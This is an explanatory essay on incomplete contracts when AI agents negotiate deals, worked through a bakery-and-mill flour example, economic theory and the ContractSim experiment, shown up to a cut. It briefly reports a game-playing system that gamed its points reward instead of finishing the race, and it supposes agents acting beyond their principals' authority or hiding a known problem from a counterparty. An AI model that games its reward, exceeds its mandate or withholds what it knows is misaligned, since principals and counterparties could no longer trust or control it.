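# Incomplete contracts between AI agents and who fills the gaps

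## What is a gap in a contract, and who can fill it?

An incomplete contract is an agreement that leaves open what the parties must do in some event that affects it. Lawyers have long dealt with such agreements, and economists have built formal theories of them since the 1980s. Oliver Hart, an economist who helped start that work, describes a complete contract as one that covers everything that can ever happen. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his revised Nobel prize lecture, Hart (2017) observes that real contracts are badly worded, ambiguous and full of omissions. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the economic theory, concedes that the literature has no clear definition of its subject.

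A contingency is an event that may or may not happen and that affects what the parties should do. A gap can be defined as a contingency for which the contract gives no answer, or none that anyone can carry out. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) formalises this definition by treating a contract as a constraint on behaviour. The contract permits every pair of plans, one for each party, that satisfies its terms with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for bad luck. It is incomplete if it permits more than one pair, or if the world can reach a state in which nobody can satisfy the terms. The first condition is very broad. It covers a supply contract that does not specify which lorry to use, even though that omission is very unlikely to cause a legal dispute.

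The subject now also applies to contracts made by software. An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that negotiates or performs deals for someone. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, and the other side of the deal is the counterparty. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, explains that purchasing suits such software because a firm can use it to bargain with suppliers it could not otherwise afford to deal with one by one. The agents' offers and acceptances set the actual terms, so a systematic error affects all the deals at once.

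### A week without the port

Suppose a bakery's AI agent buys 10 tonnes of flour a week from a mill's AI agent, on a rolling contract at 400 euros a tonne. A tonne is worth 500 euros to the bakery and normally costs the mill 350. An ordinary week produces a joint gain of 10 × (500 − 350) = 1,500 euros, of which the bakery gets 1,000 and the mill 500.

Then a port closes for a week and the mill's cost rises to 470 euros a tonne. The mill could send a substitute grade, which costs it 360 and is worth 440 to the bakery. The contract has no term on closures or substitutes.

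| Outcome for the week | Joint gain | Bakery's gain at €400 a tonne | Mill's gain at €400 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised flour | 10 × (500 − 470) = €300 | €1,000 | −€700 |
| Substitute grade | 10 × (440 − 360) = €800 | €400 | €400 |
| No delivery, no payment | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The price doesn't affect the joint gain, because the mill receives whatever the bakery pays. The two firms together do best with the substitute. At the contract price, however, delivering the promised flour instead of the substitute leaves the bakery 600 euros better off and the mill 1,100 euros worse off.

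The mill promised 10 tonnes a week and made no exception for ports. Reading that promise as applying whatever happens, and so leaving no gap, is itself an interpretation that someone has to justify. *Implied Terms and Interpretation in Contract Law* (Cohen, 1998) discusses catch-all clauses, which state that a contract's terms apply whatever happens. Such a clause would make the strict reading safe, but parties seldom write one broad enough to make a contract complete.

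Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) make the same point in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* with a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The promise looks complete, but the parties probably did not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. The flour case is less extreme because the mill can still get the promised flour, at a loss, so the strict reading is more plausible. The closure still counts as a gap because the contract does not settle whether the parties meant the promise to hold in such a week or whether the substitute would satisfy it.

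### Why contracts have gaps

Tirole sets out the three reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts: the parties cannot foresee every event, describing all the events they do foresee would cost too much, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add several reasons for leaving a gap on purpose.

Hart illustrates the lack of foresight with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term coal contract. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and the parties learn only ten years later that ash is the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The mine may be within its rights to deliver it, and can ask a high price for low-ash coal, which economists call hold-up.

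Tirole accepts that people sign contracts without thinking everything through, and gives the published lecture as an example, since nobody had defined what a proper lecture on the topic would contain. But Tirole doubts that this explains as much as economists have assumed. People who cannot describe an event in advance may still foresee how it could affect their profits, and they can write a contract around that. Suppose a research unit may produce an innovation worth V to a customer, but no one can specify the innovation beforehand. The contract can let the unit name a technique later, and let the customer either take it and pay a fixed share of V, or refuse it and pay nothing. If the parties cannot renegotiate, the unit gets the share they chose at the start, as if they had described the innovation. If they can renegotiate, the customer can refuse, bargain again and pay half of V (assuming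 that the two split the gain equally), so the unit can never secure more than half.

The flour contract could have included a clause of this type. Whenever the mill's costs rose, it would offer another grade at a price it chose, and the bakery would accept or go without. This would have covered the port closure without mentioning ports.

Other events are easy to foresee but still not worth a clause. Suppose a closure happens about once in 20 years. Compared with delivery of the promised flour, a term calling for the substitute would save the two firms 800 − 300 = 500 euros in that week, or 25 euros a year on average. A lawyer would cost more. The firms would also have to think about strikes, droughts and fires at the mill, each with its own best response. Cohen concludes that gaps tend to be efficient when, as here, many unlikely events could matter and the right answers differ widely. Shavell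 (2006), in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts*, reaches a related result with a formal model. In the model, some method of interpretation always does better than enforcing contracts literally, because a suitable way of filling gaps lets at least some parties write fewer terms.

Verification is a separate problem. A fact the parties know is verifiable only if one of them can prove it to an outsider such as a court. Anyone can confirm that a port closed, but only the mill's own books show whether its cost rose to 470 euros or only to 430. A clause that released the mill if its cost exceeded 450 euros would therefore give it a reason to overstate that cost. The bakery's valuation of the substitute is also private. Parties may leave out terms that depend on such facts because the evidence would cost too much, or because they expect a court to get the facts wrong.

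Parties also leave some gaps deliberately. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, an experimental study of missing contract terms, describe parties who know they disagree about a contingency and prefer to sign without resolving it. Their standard example is the clause in a company takeover that lets the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change", which the parties leave vague because they could not agree on anything precise. A party may also keep quiet to avoid revealing what it knows. If the mill has heard that the port is due for repairs, raising the subject of closures would invite the bakery to ask for a lower price. Some parties fear proposing a clause about trouble will make them look quarrelsome. Others plan to renegotiate once they know more, or expect a judge to have better information later than they do now.

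These causes matter to whoever fills the gap. Arbel and Hoffman argue that when the parties overlooked an event or didn't bother to write it down, the rest of the document still contains evidence of what they would have wanted. When the parties disagreed, there was no common intention to find. Arbel and Hoffman call only this last case a "true gap" and think it is rarer than most scholars suppose. They also admit that outsiders can't easily tell why a contract is silent, which seems to us a considerable problem for anyone who wants to treat these cases differently.

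### Reading a term and supplying one

Lawyers distinguish interpretation from construction. *Contracts, Constitutions, and Getting the Interpretation-Construction Distinction Right* (Klass, 2020) uses "interpretation" for identifying what the parties' words mean and "construction" for determining their legal effect. Whether the contract's word for flour includes the substitute grade is a question of interpretation, which trade practice or the agents' earlier messages might answer. If the word does not include the substitute, whether the mill may still send it during a closure is a question of construction. The law often answers such questions with a default rule, which supplies a term unless the parties chose another.

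The distinction between interpretation and construction goes back to Francis Lieber, who wrote in 1839 that construction takes over when interpretation cannot provide an answer, for instance in cases the drafters did not foresee. Klass objects that construction is always necessary, because even clear words have legal effect only because a legal rule gives it to them. Courts refuse to enforce clear terms that break a minimum wage law, for example, or that one party obtained by fraud.

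Klass's objection seems correct, and it bears on the strict reading of the flour contract. The argument that the mill must deliver because it promised to relies on more than the contract's words. It also relies on a rule that unqualified promises hold in all circumstances. That rule may be a good one, but adopting it is a choice, and the bakery gains from it. Lieber's boundary remains useful for the narrower purpose of marking where the parties' words stop helping. The location of that point is partly an empirical question, and Arbel and Hoffman's experiments suggest that it comes later than scholars had assumed.

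### AI agents and legal agents

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares the different meanings that computer scientists and lawyers give the word "agent". In the standard computer science account, a rational agent picks the action it expects to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. In law, agency is a relationship of trust in which one person agrees to have another act on the first person's behalf and under the first person's control, and the other consents.

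An AI agent fits the first description but may not fit the second. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", more like a telephone than an employee. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus behind this position but finds it less secure than it looks, because the Restatement limits its statement to the present and cites only one article in support. Some scholars argue that agents are already expected under agency law to use discretion and even depart from instructions, so capable software is not such an unusual case. Others argue that a relationship between a person and a program would be unrecognisable as agency. A possible compromise is that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

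Under the Restatement's approach, the parties to the flour contract are the bakery and the mill, regardless of which programs exchanged the messages. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, in a case about a chatbot that had wrongly promised an Air Canada customer a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives".

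### Five ways to fill the gap

Someone or something has to settle what happens in the week of the closure. Economists call the right to decide what a contract leaves undecided the residual control right. There are five main candidates for the work of filling the gap:

- The two AI agents can settle the matter between themselves, for example by agreeing on the substitute at 380 euros a tonne.
- A model judge, meaning a language model that is not a party to the deal, can read the contract and state what it requires.
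- A court, or an arbitrator whom the parties appoint as a private judge, can supply a term, and Speidel (1982), in *Restatement Second*, traces how American law came to allow this even for a missing price.
- An escrow arrangement, in which a third party or a program holds money or goods until stated conditions hold, can release the bakery's payment or keep it back.
- Reputation can lead each firm to accept a reasonable adjustment this week, because it wants to go on trading with the other and with firms that hear about the dispute.

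Cohen treats a detailed contract as one more entry on a list like this, and suggests it was historically a late one. On this account, people began with agreements that were as incomplete as possible, and wrote more down as the other arrangements failed. So a gap is not a defect where one of the alternatives works better than a clause would. It is harder to say how well each alternative works when software negotiated the contract.

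### Silence in the mandate

Suppose the two agents agree on the substitute at 380 euros. That fills the gap in the contract, but it may not be what either principal authorised. Each agent works under a mandate, the recorded instruction and limits that its principal gave it. The bakery's mandate might be to buy 10 tonnes of bread flour a week and pay no more than 420 euros a tonne. The substitute is within the price limit, but the mandate leaves open whether it counts as bread flour and whether the owner would accept a lower grade for a week. So there is a gap in the bakery's instructions as well as in the contract, and the mill's instructions may have gaps of their own.

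This problem also arises with human agents. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., wants it in a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and gets on the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant can choose between couriers at 150, 100 and 75 dollars, and picks the most expensive. Under agency law, the question is whether the assistant reasonably believed that the instruction covered this choice. The unstated part of the permission is called implied authority. The flour is a harder case because the substitute changes what the principal receives, while the choice of courier affected the cost and manner of delivery.

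One answer is that the agent should ask. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for individuals, checks, among other duties, that an agent takes binding steps only within its authority and asks before going beyond it. This works if the agent can tell where its authority ends, but an agent that takes "flour" to include the substitute will see no reason to ask.

Better instructions would help, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that we should expect gaps in any instructions to an AI system. The people who write them cannot think of everything, and they limit their effort, as people who draft contracts do. In one of their examples, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system scored well by circling the targets and never finished the race. Law and shared custom supply much of what people leave unsaid in their agreements,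 and the two researchers propose work on AI systems that could draw on the same sources.

Arbel and Hoffman also expect the second layer to matter in court. The text of a contract that people negotiate is evidence of what they wanted, but when AI agents write the contract, the principals may never have read or considered the disputed clause. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that judges may then have to look for intention in the principals' instructions. In the flour case, a judge would find a price limit and a quantity in those instructions, but nothing about what to do when a port closes.

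## Why does it matter who decides when a contract is silent?

The port closure leaves the bakery and the mill with a decision that their contract does not cover. Much of the economics of such decisions goes back to *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, in which Grossman and Hart (1986) set out to explain why a firm would buy its supplier when it could just sign a contract with it. They distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from residual control rights, which cover everything else. In their theory, the owner of an asset holds the residual rights over it, and someone who buys the asset is paying for those rights.

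Suppose a publisher orders copies of a book from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the press decides whether to have one. The publisher could have bought that specific right in advance. But a business involves many decisions, any of which might turn out to matter, and listing them all can cost more than buying general control.

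Under this rule, each firm in the flour contract has a veto. The mill owns the grain and the machinery, so it decides what to load. The bakery decides what to accept and pay for. A judge who read the mill's promise strictly would take away the mill's veto and let the bakery insist on the promised flour. So anyone who interprets the contract also determines which firm gets to decide.

The mill may be able to walk away even if it has no legal right to. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) assume, as they did in 1988, that when no trade takes place, a judge cannot tell whether the seller refused to supply or the buyer refused to accept, and so cannot punish either for breach. That assumption seems too strong when the lorry never left the mill, but more realistic when the dispute is about whether a delivery was good enough to accept.

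### Bargaining in the week of the closure

Grossman and Hart's model runs in this order:

1. The two firms sign a contract that allocates control and may include a payment from one to the other.
2. Each firm separately makes investments that suit it to this particular partner. The contract cannot specify them.
3. Both firms learn what has happened and what they could now do about it.
4. They renegotiate at no cost and split the extra gain equally. If they did not, each would use its own rights in its own interest.

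Each firm's fallback is what it gets if the two firms don't reach a new bargain. Because talking is free and both firms know the same facts, they always end up doing what is jointly best. The fallback never happens, but it still determines how much each firm gets.

In the flour case, the substitute brings the two firms 500 euros more than the promised flour. If the bakery may insist on the promised flour, each firm gets its fallback plus 250 euros. If the mill may walk away, both fallbacks are zero and each firm gets half of the substitute's 800 euros. If the contract instead let the mill choose the grade at the usual price, the mill would send the substitute without bargaining.

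| Right to decide | Fallback (bakery / mill) | Result after bargaining (bakery / mill) | Price of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery may insist on the promised flour | €1,000 / −€700 | €1,250 / −€450 | €315 a tonne |
| Mill may walk away | €0 / €0 | €400 / €400 | €400 a tonne |
| Mill may choose the grade at the contract price | €400 / €400 | €400 / €400 | €400 a tonne |

The total is 800 euros in every row, but the right to insist is worth 850 euros to the bakery. The bakery uses that right to get a discount of 85 euros a tonne for accepting flour worth only 60 euros a tonne less to it. This is hold-up, as with the power plant and the coal mine. A mill that can walk away has similar power over a bakery that cannot find another supplier in time. In Hart and Moore's example of a wedding, the family can choose among many caterers and the caterer among many weddings six months beforehand,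 but a week beforehand each is more or less stuck with the other.

A shift of 850 euros need not be an economic problem if the firms know who will decide, because they can then allow for it when they set the price. If a closure happens once in 20 years, the right to insist is worth 42.50 euros a year, or about 8 cents on each of the 520 tonnes the bakery buys. If nobody can say whether a court, a model judge or the two agents will fill the gap, neither firm knows which rights the price covers.

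Who decides matters more if the firms cannot renegotiate. If the bakery insists on the promised flour, the two firms together lose 500 euros, and if the mill walks away, they lose the whole 800. Letting the mill choose the grade costs them nothing in this example, because the substitute also happens to be better for the mill.

### Who prepares for trouble

Grossman and Hart are mainly concerned with what happens before the trouble starts. With free renegotiation, the firms always make the best of their situation, but they may have prepared for it badly.

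Suppose some disruption is certain to come, though neither firm can describe it in advance. For 300 euros, the bakery can buy a backup blending machine that makes the substitute worth 490 euros a tonne instead of 440. That adds 500 euros to the joint gain, so the purchase is worthwhile for the two firms together. The bakery's own return, under an equal split, is

½ × (what the machine adds in the fallback) + ½ × (what it adds in the jointly best outcome).

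If the fallback is the promised flour, or no flour at all, the machine adds nothing to the fallback's value. The bakery's return on the machine is then ½ × 0 + ½ × 500 = 250 euros, which is less than the machine costs, so the bakery does not buy it. If the mill may choose the grade at the contract price, the fallback is already the substitute. The return is then ½ × 500 + ½ × 500 = 500 euros, and the bakery buys the machine. Perhaps surprisingly, the bakery prepares properly when the mill holds the right to decide.

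If only one firm cares much about a decision, that firm should generally control it. If both care, any allocation of control discourages at least one firm's investment, and the best allocation does the least damage. This is also why a firm does not gain by buying every supplier. The new owner cannot promise to interfere only when interference helps, because residual rights by definition cover decisions that nobody could list beforehand. The supplier's manager expects some interference and so puts in less effort.

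*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the argument to larger groups. In one example, a chef on a luxury yacht can learn a new cuisine at a personal cost of 100, and the skill would be worth 240 to the yacht's one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later needs the agreement of both the skipper and the customer. A three-way split brings the chef only 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this particular skipper, gets half of the 240, and learns it.

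If the skipper can make a similar investment, the customer should own the yacht despite investing nothing, because neither of the others can earn anything without the customer. The example also shows that an additional veto can do harm. If the flour also needed a warehouse's consent to move, and the three split the gain equally, the bakery would keep only about 167 of the 500 euros.

All this depends on investments that the contract cannot cover. If the firms could write the blending machine into the contract and share its cost, it would not matter who held the residual rights. By 2008 Hart and Moore themselves thought that economists had overemphasised such investments, and doubted that they alone explained how firms are organised.

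### Can a clever contract make gaps harmless?

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) challenges the theory's foundations. It generalises Tirole's example of the innovation contract, in which the parties agree on payoffs first and fill in the physical details later. Firms in these models must be able to foresee their payoffs, or they could not decide how much to invest. Maskin and Tirole prove that, under fairly general conditions, a contract about payoffs does as well as one that describes everything.

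The general version uses fines to stop the parties from lying about their payoffs. Suppose the mill announces that supplying 10 tonnes of the promised flour would cost it 4,700 euros, when the true figure is 4,300. The bakery knows the true figure and challenges the announcement. The mill pays the bakery a large fine and must then choose between delivering the flour for free and paying 4,500 euros to be excused.

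If its costs really were 4,700 euros, the mill would pay the 4,500 to be excused. Its costs are 4,300, so it delivers, which shows that it lied. If the bakery had challenged a true announcement, the mill would have paid the 4,500 and the bakery would have owed a third party twice the fine. Both firms can foresee these outcomes, so the mill doesn't lie, the bakery doesn't make a false challenge, and nobody pays anything. In a shorter version, the mill proposes an action and a payment, and the bakery accepts.

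This assumes that the bakery knows the mill's costs. Maskin and Tirole conjecture, but do not prove, that their result still holds when there is private information. They also describe cases in which the missing description does matter. Suppose a widget comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if not, and the colour does not affect its value. A contract that mentions colour can reward effort without exposing the worker to bad luck. If nobody thought of colour beforehand, the worker's pay has to depend on quality, which is partly due to chance.

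More seriously, the basic mechanism fails if the firms can renegotiate. When the bakery is about to pay a fine to an outsider, both firms would rather cancel the contract and split the money. A mill that expects a share may then deliberately make a valid challenge fail. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the parties register the contract publicly and add a clause that lets either of them collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second contract. Hart pointed out to them that the parties might avoid this by trading through a middleman. Maskin and Tirole also show that a fine of random size can work despite renegotiation if the parties are even slightly averse to risk. They accept that renegotiation is common in practice, but say that no theory yet explains why rational parties could not rule it out.

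Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied with a model in which the parties could trade many goods, only one of which turns out to be worth trading. A contract gets them close to the best possible result if they can commit not to renegotiate it, but otherwise they do about as well without a contract as with one. Both results hold whether or not the parties can describe the goods in advance.

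The dispute is therefore more about commitment than foresight. Maskin and Tirole seem right that indescribable events alone don't explain why contracts are incomplete. That does little to weaken the conclusions about who should hold residual rights, as long as parties do renegotiate. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, calls the literature's insights about ownership valuable and objects only to its foundations.

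People also handle these mechanisms badly. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) tested one in a laboratory and found that it often failed to produce honest answers, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) attribute the problem to the large fines, which lead people to retaliate against partners who used arbitration properly. When they redesigned a mechanism to account for this retaliation, people answered honestly much more often.

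### Contracts as reference points

In their 2008 paper, Hart and Moore drop the assumption that renegotiation always leads to the best outcome. They distinguish performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which a court cannot enforce. For example, a judge can determine whether a caterer served food at a wedding, but not whether the cake was good.

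In Hart and Moore's account, people willingly perform in the spirit of a contract when they get what they feel entitled to. The contract determines what they feel entitled to, because nobody feels entitled to more than the best outcome it permits. If it permits several outcomes, each side feels entitled to its own favourite. Someone who gets less feels aggrieved and holds back, which Hart and Moore call shading. Each euro of grievance leads to θ euros of harm to the other side, where θ is between 0 and 1.

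Suppose the mill may walk away and the contract has no price for the substitute. Both firms gain at any price between 360 and 440 euros a tonne. The mill feels entitled to 440 and the bakery to 360, so their grievances add up to 80 euros a tonne whatever price they agree on, or 800 euros for the week. If θ is 0.25, shading destroys 200 of the 800 euros of joint gain. Further bargaining does not help, because a higher price reduces the mill's grievance and increases the bakery's by the same amount. Mechanisms like Maskin and Tirole's don't help either, because each side compares its result with everything the mechanism could have produced.

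The firms could avoid the quarrel by fixing a price for the substitute when they sign. Hart and Moore think the timing matters because many mills and bakeries are competing at that point, so both sides can accept the market price as fair.

A rigid price, however, may rule out trades that would benefit both firms. At a fixed 400 euros a tonne, a mill that is free to walk away will not supply flour during a port closure, when supplying it costs 470 euros. If the firms instead agreed on a range of 400 to 470 euros, they would have 70 euros a tonne to argue about in every ordinary week. Even if θ were only 0.01, shading would cost 7 euros a week, or more than 7,000 euros over 20 years, to save one week's trade worth 300 euros. A clause that raised the price only when the port closed would be much better, because nobody can argue about whether a port is closed. Hart and Moore expect trouble mainly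 where the price depends on something more subjective, such as one side's costs.

When Hart and Moore published this theory, they admitted that no single experiment supported their exact assumptions. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder then tested the theory in an experiment. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011), they report significant shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. In an earlier version (2008), they also report that people often used rigid contracts even though these ruled out some trades, and that competition beforehand made the terms seem legitimate.

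### Which assumptions hold for AI agents?

These theories and experiments are about people, and AI agents may not meet all of their assumptions.

The theory of hold-up depends on self-interest, but the interest can be the principal's. The bakery's owner decides whether to buy the blending machine, and will not buy it if most of the benefit goes to the mill. The software that bargains for the owner need not want anything for the theory to apply, but how well it bargains matters. Grossman and Hart's argument holds for many unequal divisions of the gain, though the amounts change. If the bakery's agent usually secured only a fifth of any extra gain, the machine would bring the owner 100 euros instead of 250 wherever the fallback made no use of it. An owner who has no idea how the agent will bargain cannot work out how much the machine would bring in.

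Software could let the two agents renegotiate with little delay or expense, and they might settle on the substitute within seconds of the closure. That would reduce the risk of losing 500 euros because nobody got round to talking. It would not remove hold-up, which appears in its purest form in a model where renegotiation costs nothing. It would also make the fines in Maskin and Tirole's basic mechanism harder to sustain, unless the agents' principals could bind them not to reopen the deal. The talks may still fail if only the mill knows its costs and its agent holds out for too much. They may also fail if the mill's agent has no authority to sell flour at 315 euros a tonne, even when the alternative is a larger loss.

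AI agents might do better than people with mechanisms that depend on long chains of reasoning and on participants not taking offence at being fined. This needs to be tested in experiments with AI agents, because the results with human subjects do not settle it.

The account of contracts as reference points depends more on human psychology than the others do. Without grievance and shading, the argument for rigid terms largely disappears, and two indifferent programs could safely leave the price open. But an agent may still deliver only what the contract literally requires, for instance because its principal rewards it only for cost savings. Hart and Moore allow that their shading costs could stand for other losses, such as the cost of haggling.

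The principals can feel aggrieved too. A bakery owner who finds the wrong flour on the lorry may delay payment or refuse the mill a small favour, even if both agents treat the matter as closed. Hart and Moore believe that the process of making a contract strongly influences what each side expects from it. An owner who left that process to software may never have formed those expectations.

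## Can AI agents write contracts without gaps, and do they keep them?

A clause on port closures would have spared the bakery and the mill most of their trouble. They left it out because a lawyer would have cost more than the 25 euros a year that the clause was worth. Software that drafts such a clause for a few cents would make it worth including, and some economists hope that this software will make contracts much more complete.

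In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make the hopeful argument that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. The costs of these tasks are transaction costs, the costs of using markets. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that such costs do much to shape how firms organise themselves. An agent can also bargain with many counterparties at once for months, because this uses computing power rather than a person's working time.

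*AI and the law* (2024) uses a simple model to show how costs affect the number of gaps in a contract. The buyer of a used van can pay a lawyer to fill more gaps in advance, or save that money and risk paying a trial lawyer later. Each gap costs more to fill than the last, so the buyer stops when filling the next one would cost as much as it saves.

Suppose the bakery and the mill redraft their contract every year, and that clauses on port closures, strikes, droughts and fires are worth 25, 10, 4 and 1 euros a year. If each clause costs 300 euros to draft, they write none. If it costs 2 euros, they write all but the fire clause. Cheaper drafting lets the contract cover more events, but some will always be too unlikely to be worth a clause.

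Writing a complete contract also requires knowing what the principal wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, agree that AI agents are likely to make transactions much easier, but like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, they expect principals to leave gaps in their instructions. The bakery's agent can write a clause on substitute grades in seconds, but it can propose a sensible price only if it knows that the substitute is worth 440 euros a tonne to the bakery. Shahidi and colleagues expect errors both from principals who cannot say exactly what they want and from agents that misread them, and regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

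### Cheap drafting still leaves contracts coarse

*Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) models a contract whose cost rises in proportion to its length. To save on clauses, parties may write a rigid contract, which requires the same conduct whatever happens, or one that leaves discretion by not fully specifying the conduct. The flour contract is rigid about the 10 tonnes and leaves discretion over the choice of lorry. If writing costs are the only obstacle, the hopeful argument works, and cheaper clauses should reduce both rigidity and discretion.

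*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its model, a buyer offers a supplier a menu of promised actions and payments. The supplier's action can take any value on a continuous scale, and the buyer can fine the supplier only by proving that the supplier did something other than what it promised. The buyer must therefore decide how finely the contract and the evidence will distinguish between actions. Some costs come up front, such as foreseeing events and drafting language that a court will understand, and others come afterwards, such as producing evidence of what happened.

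If there are any up-front costs, however small, the best contract distinguishes only a finite number of actions. Suppose flour quality runs along a continuous scale and the contract treats every quality within a band of width t as the same. Splitting the band would match the promised quality slightly better to the mill's circumstances. The loss from a small mismatch grows with the square of its size, and the share of cases affected is proportional to t, so the gain from splitting is proportional to t³. The drafting cost is proportional to t², because the contract now has to distinguish every quality in the upper half of the band from every quality in the lower half. When the band is narrow enough, the cost of splitting it therefore exceeds the gain.

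Suppose splitting a band of width t brings a gain of t³ and costs 0.01 × t². Splitting is then worthwhile only if t is greater than 0.01. If AI agents cut the cost a hundredfold, splitting is worthwhile until the bands are 0.0001 wide. The contract becomes much finer, but its bands will always have some width unless drafting is free.

Corrao and colleagues show that when the cost of proof is the only cost, the best contract is fully detailed, even if proof is expensive. The buyer pays only for evidence about what the supplier does, and can allow for that expense when choosing what to ask for. When both costs are present, contracts are always coarse. In the model, the number of distinctions a contract makes also has an upper limit, which does not rise with the stakes. That may explain why even billion-dollar contracts contain phrases like "best efforts".

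A coarse contract has a term that applies to every quality of flour, but many different qualities count as good performance under it. This differs from the flour contract's gap, where no term covers ports. The parties may still argue about whether a particular delivery falls within the accepted range.

Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, applies this theory to AI agents and accepts that cheaper drafting should lead to fuller contracts, but thinks limits on computation and problems of proof could get in the way. For instance, data logs and a system's own explanations may not satisfy a court. In the model of Corrao and colleagues, expensive proof alone would not make contracts coarse, so the objection about proof is most convincing for facts that nobody can prove at any price. How much the bakery privately values the substitute grade may be one such fact.

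### The cost of thinking ahead

Parties also have to work out what could go wrong before they can write a contract that covers it. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, focuses on the effort this takes and shows that contracts can be too complete as well as too incomplete.

Suppose the bakery orders a standard flour for a new product, and there is a 20% chance that it is the wrong flour. Using the wrong flour would cost the bakery 10,000 euros. The mill can fix the problem after delivery for 1,000 euros, or at no extra cost if somebody notices it before the firms sign. Noticing it early therefore saves the two firms 1,000 euros between them.

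The bakery has a stronger reason to look, because the mill can demand half the gain from a late correction. That gain is 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 euros, so the bakery would pay the mill 4,500 euros in addition to bearing the 1,000 euros.

The bakery gets a little of this back through a lower initial price, because the mill knows it may profit later. Suppose the mill believes the bakery would notice a real problem half the time. When the bakery asks for the standard flour anyway, the mill puts the remaining chance of a problem at (0.2 × 0.5) / 0.9, or about 11%, so it gives a discount of 0.11 × ½ × 10,000, or about 556 euros. Finding a real problem is then worth 1,000 + 4,500 − 556 = 4,944 euros to the bakery, almost five times what it is worth to the two firms together.

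In this example, the bakery spends too much on looking for problems. If late corrections were free, all of that spending would be a waste for the bakery and the mill taken together. If late corrections cost nearly as much as they saved, the bakery would search too little, because the mill would share the benefit of an early discovery but not the cost of the search.

AI agents may make the search much easier, but the bakery's motive for searching remains the same. Some of the extra thinking would go into deciding who pays for a surprise, without reducing its cost. The mill's agent might also discover the problem and keep quiet about it. Tirole shows that a seller gains from hiding the problem under the same condition that makes the buyer search too hard. A buyer does best if it is clever but doesn't appear so, because the seller gives a larger discount to a buyer it expects to miss things.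 A bakery known to use a very capable agent might lose that discount.

Even small costs can prevent a worthwhile agreement if they arise before the parties start bargaining. *Costly Coasian Contracts* explains this as a strategic problem. If the mill expects to get only 1 euro of the 25-euro benefit from a port clause, it will not spend 2 euros preparing to discuss one. The parties may therefore never write the clause, even though its benefit is many times its cost.

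### Gaps that parties want to keep

Some gaps would remain even if drafting and thinking took no time or effort. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) credits Bernheim and Whinston (1998) with first noting that ambiguity might be useful in contracts. Their paper, *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argues that if a court cannot verify one part of the performance, the parties may do better to leave another part unspecified, even though the court could verify that part.

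For example, the bakery may notice that the mill has been careless with the flour but be unable to prove it. If the contract requires the bakery to buy 10 tonnes every week, it must keep buying that amount however careless the mill becomes. If the contract leaves the quantity open, the bakery can order less after a bad week, which gives the mill a reason to take care. The firms may therefore prefer not to fix the quantity, even though a court could easily verify it, and an AI agent that fills in every blank would then make the contract worse.

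### What AI agents negotiate in ContractSim

These theories all assume that the parties write the best contract available to them. Sajja and Zimmermann tested whether AI agents do so with ContractSim, a simulated supply relationship in which agents negotiate a contract in one stage and carry one out in the next.

In the main version, a customer with 200 dollars buys pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer over 11 weeks, with six payment weeks alternating with five delivery weeks. The customer knows how much it values each dish, and the caterer knows the risks to its supplies. The experiment has six environments, combining no, low or high uncertainty with either low or high values for the dishes and the caterer's starting cash.

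High uncertainty makes the caterer's job hard. Mozzarella costs either 1 or 3 dollars a unit, with equal probability. An order of six units may bring between three and six, but the caterer pays for all six. Up to two units of each stored ingredient spoil between deliveries.

The agents have 50 rounds to agree on a contract in ordinary language. A separate language model then translates the text into prices, weekly quantities, a payment schedule and any of four contingency clauses. These clauses can let the caterer substitute one dish for another, let the customer deduct money for missing dishes, carry a shortfall over to the next delivery, or end the deal after a breach. The translator must leave missing terms blank rather than guess.

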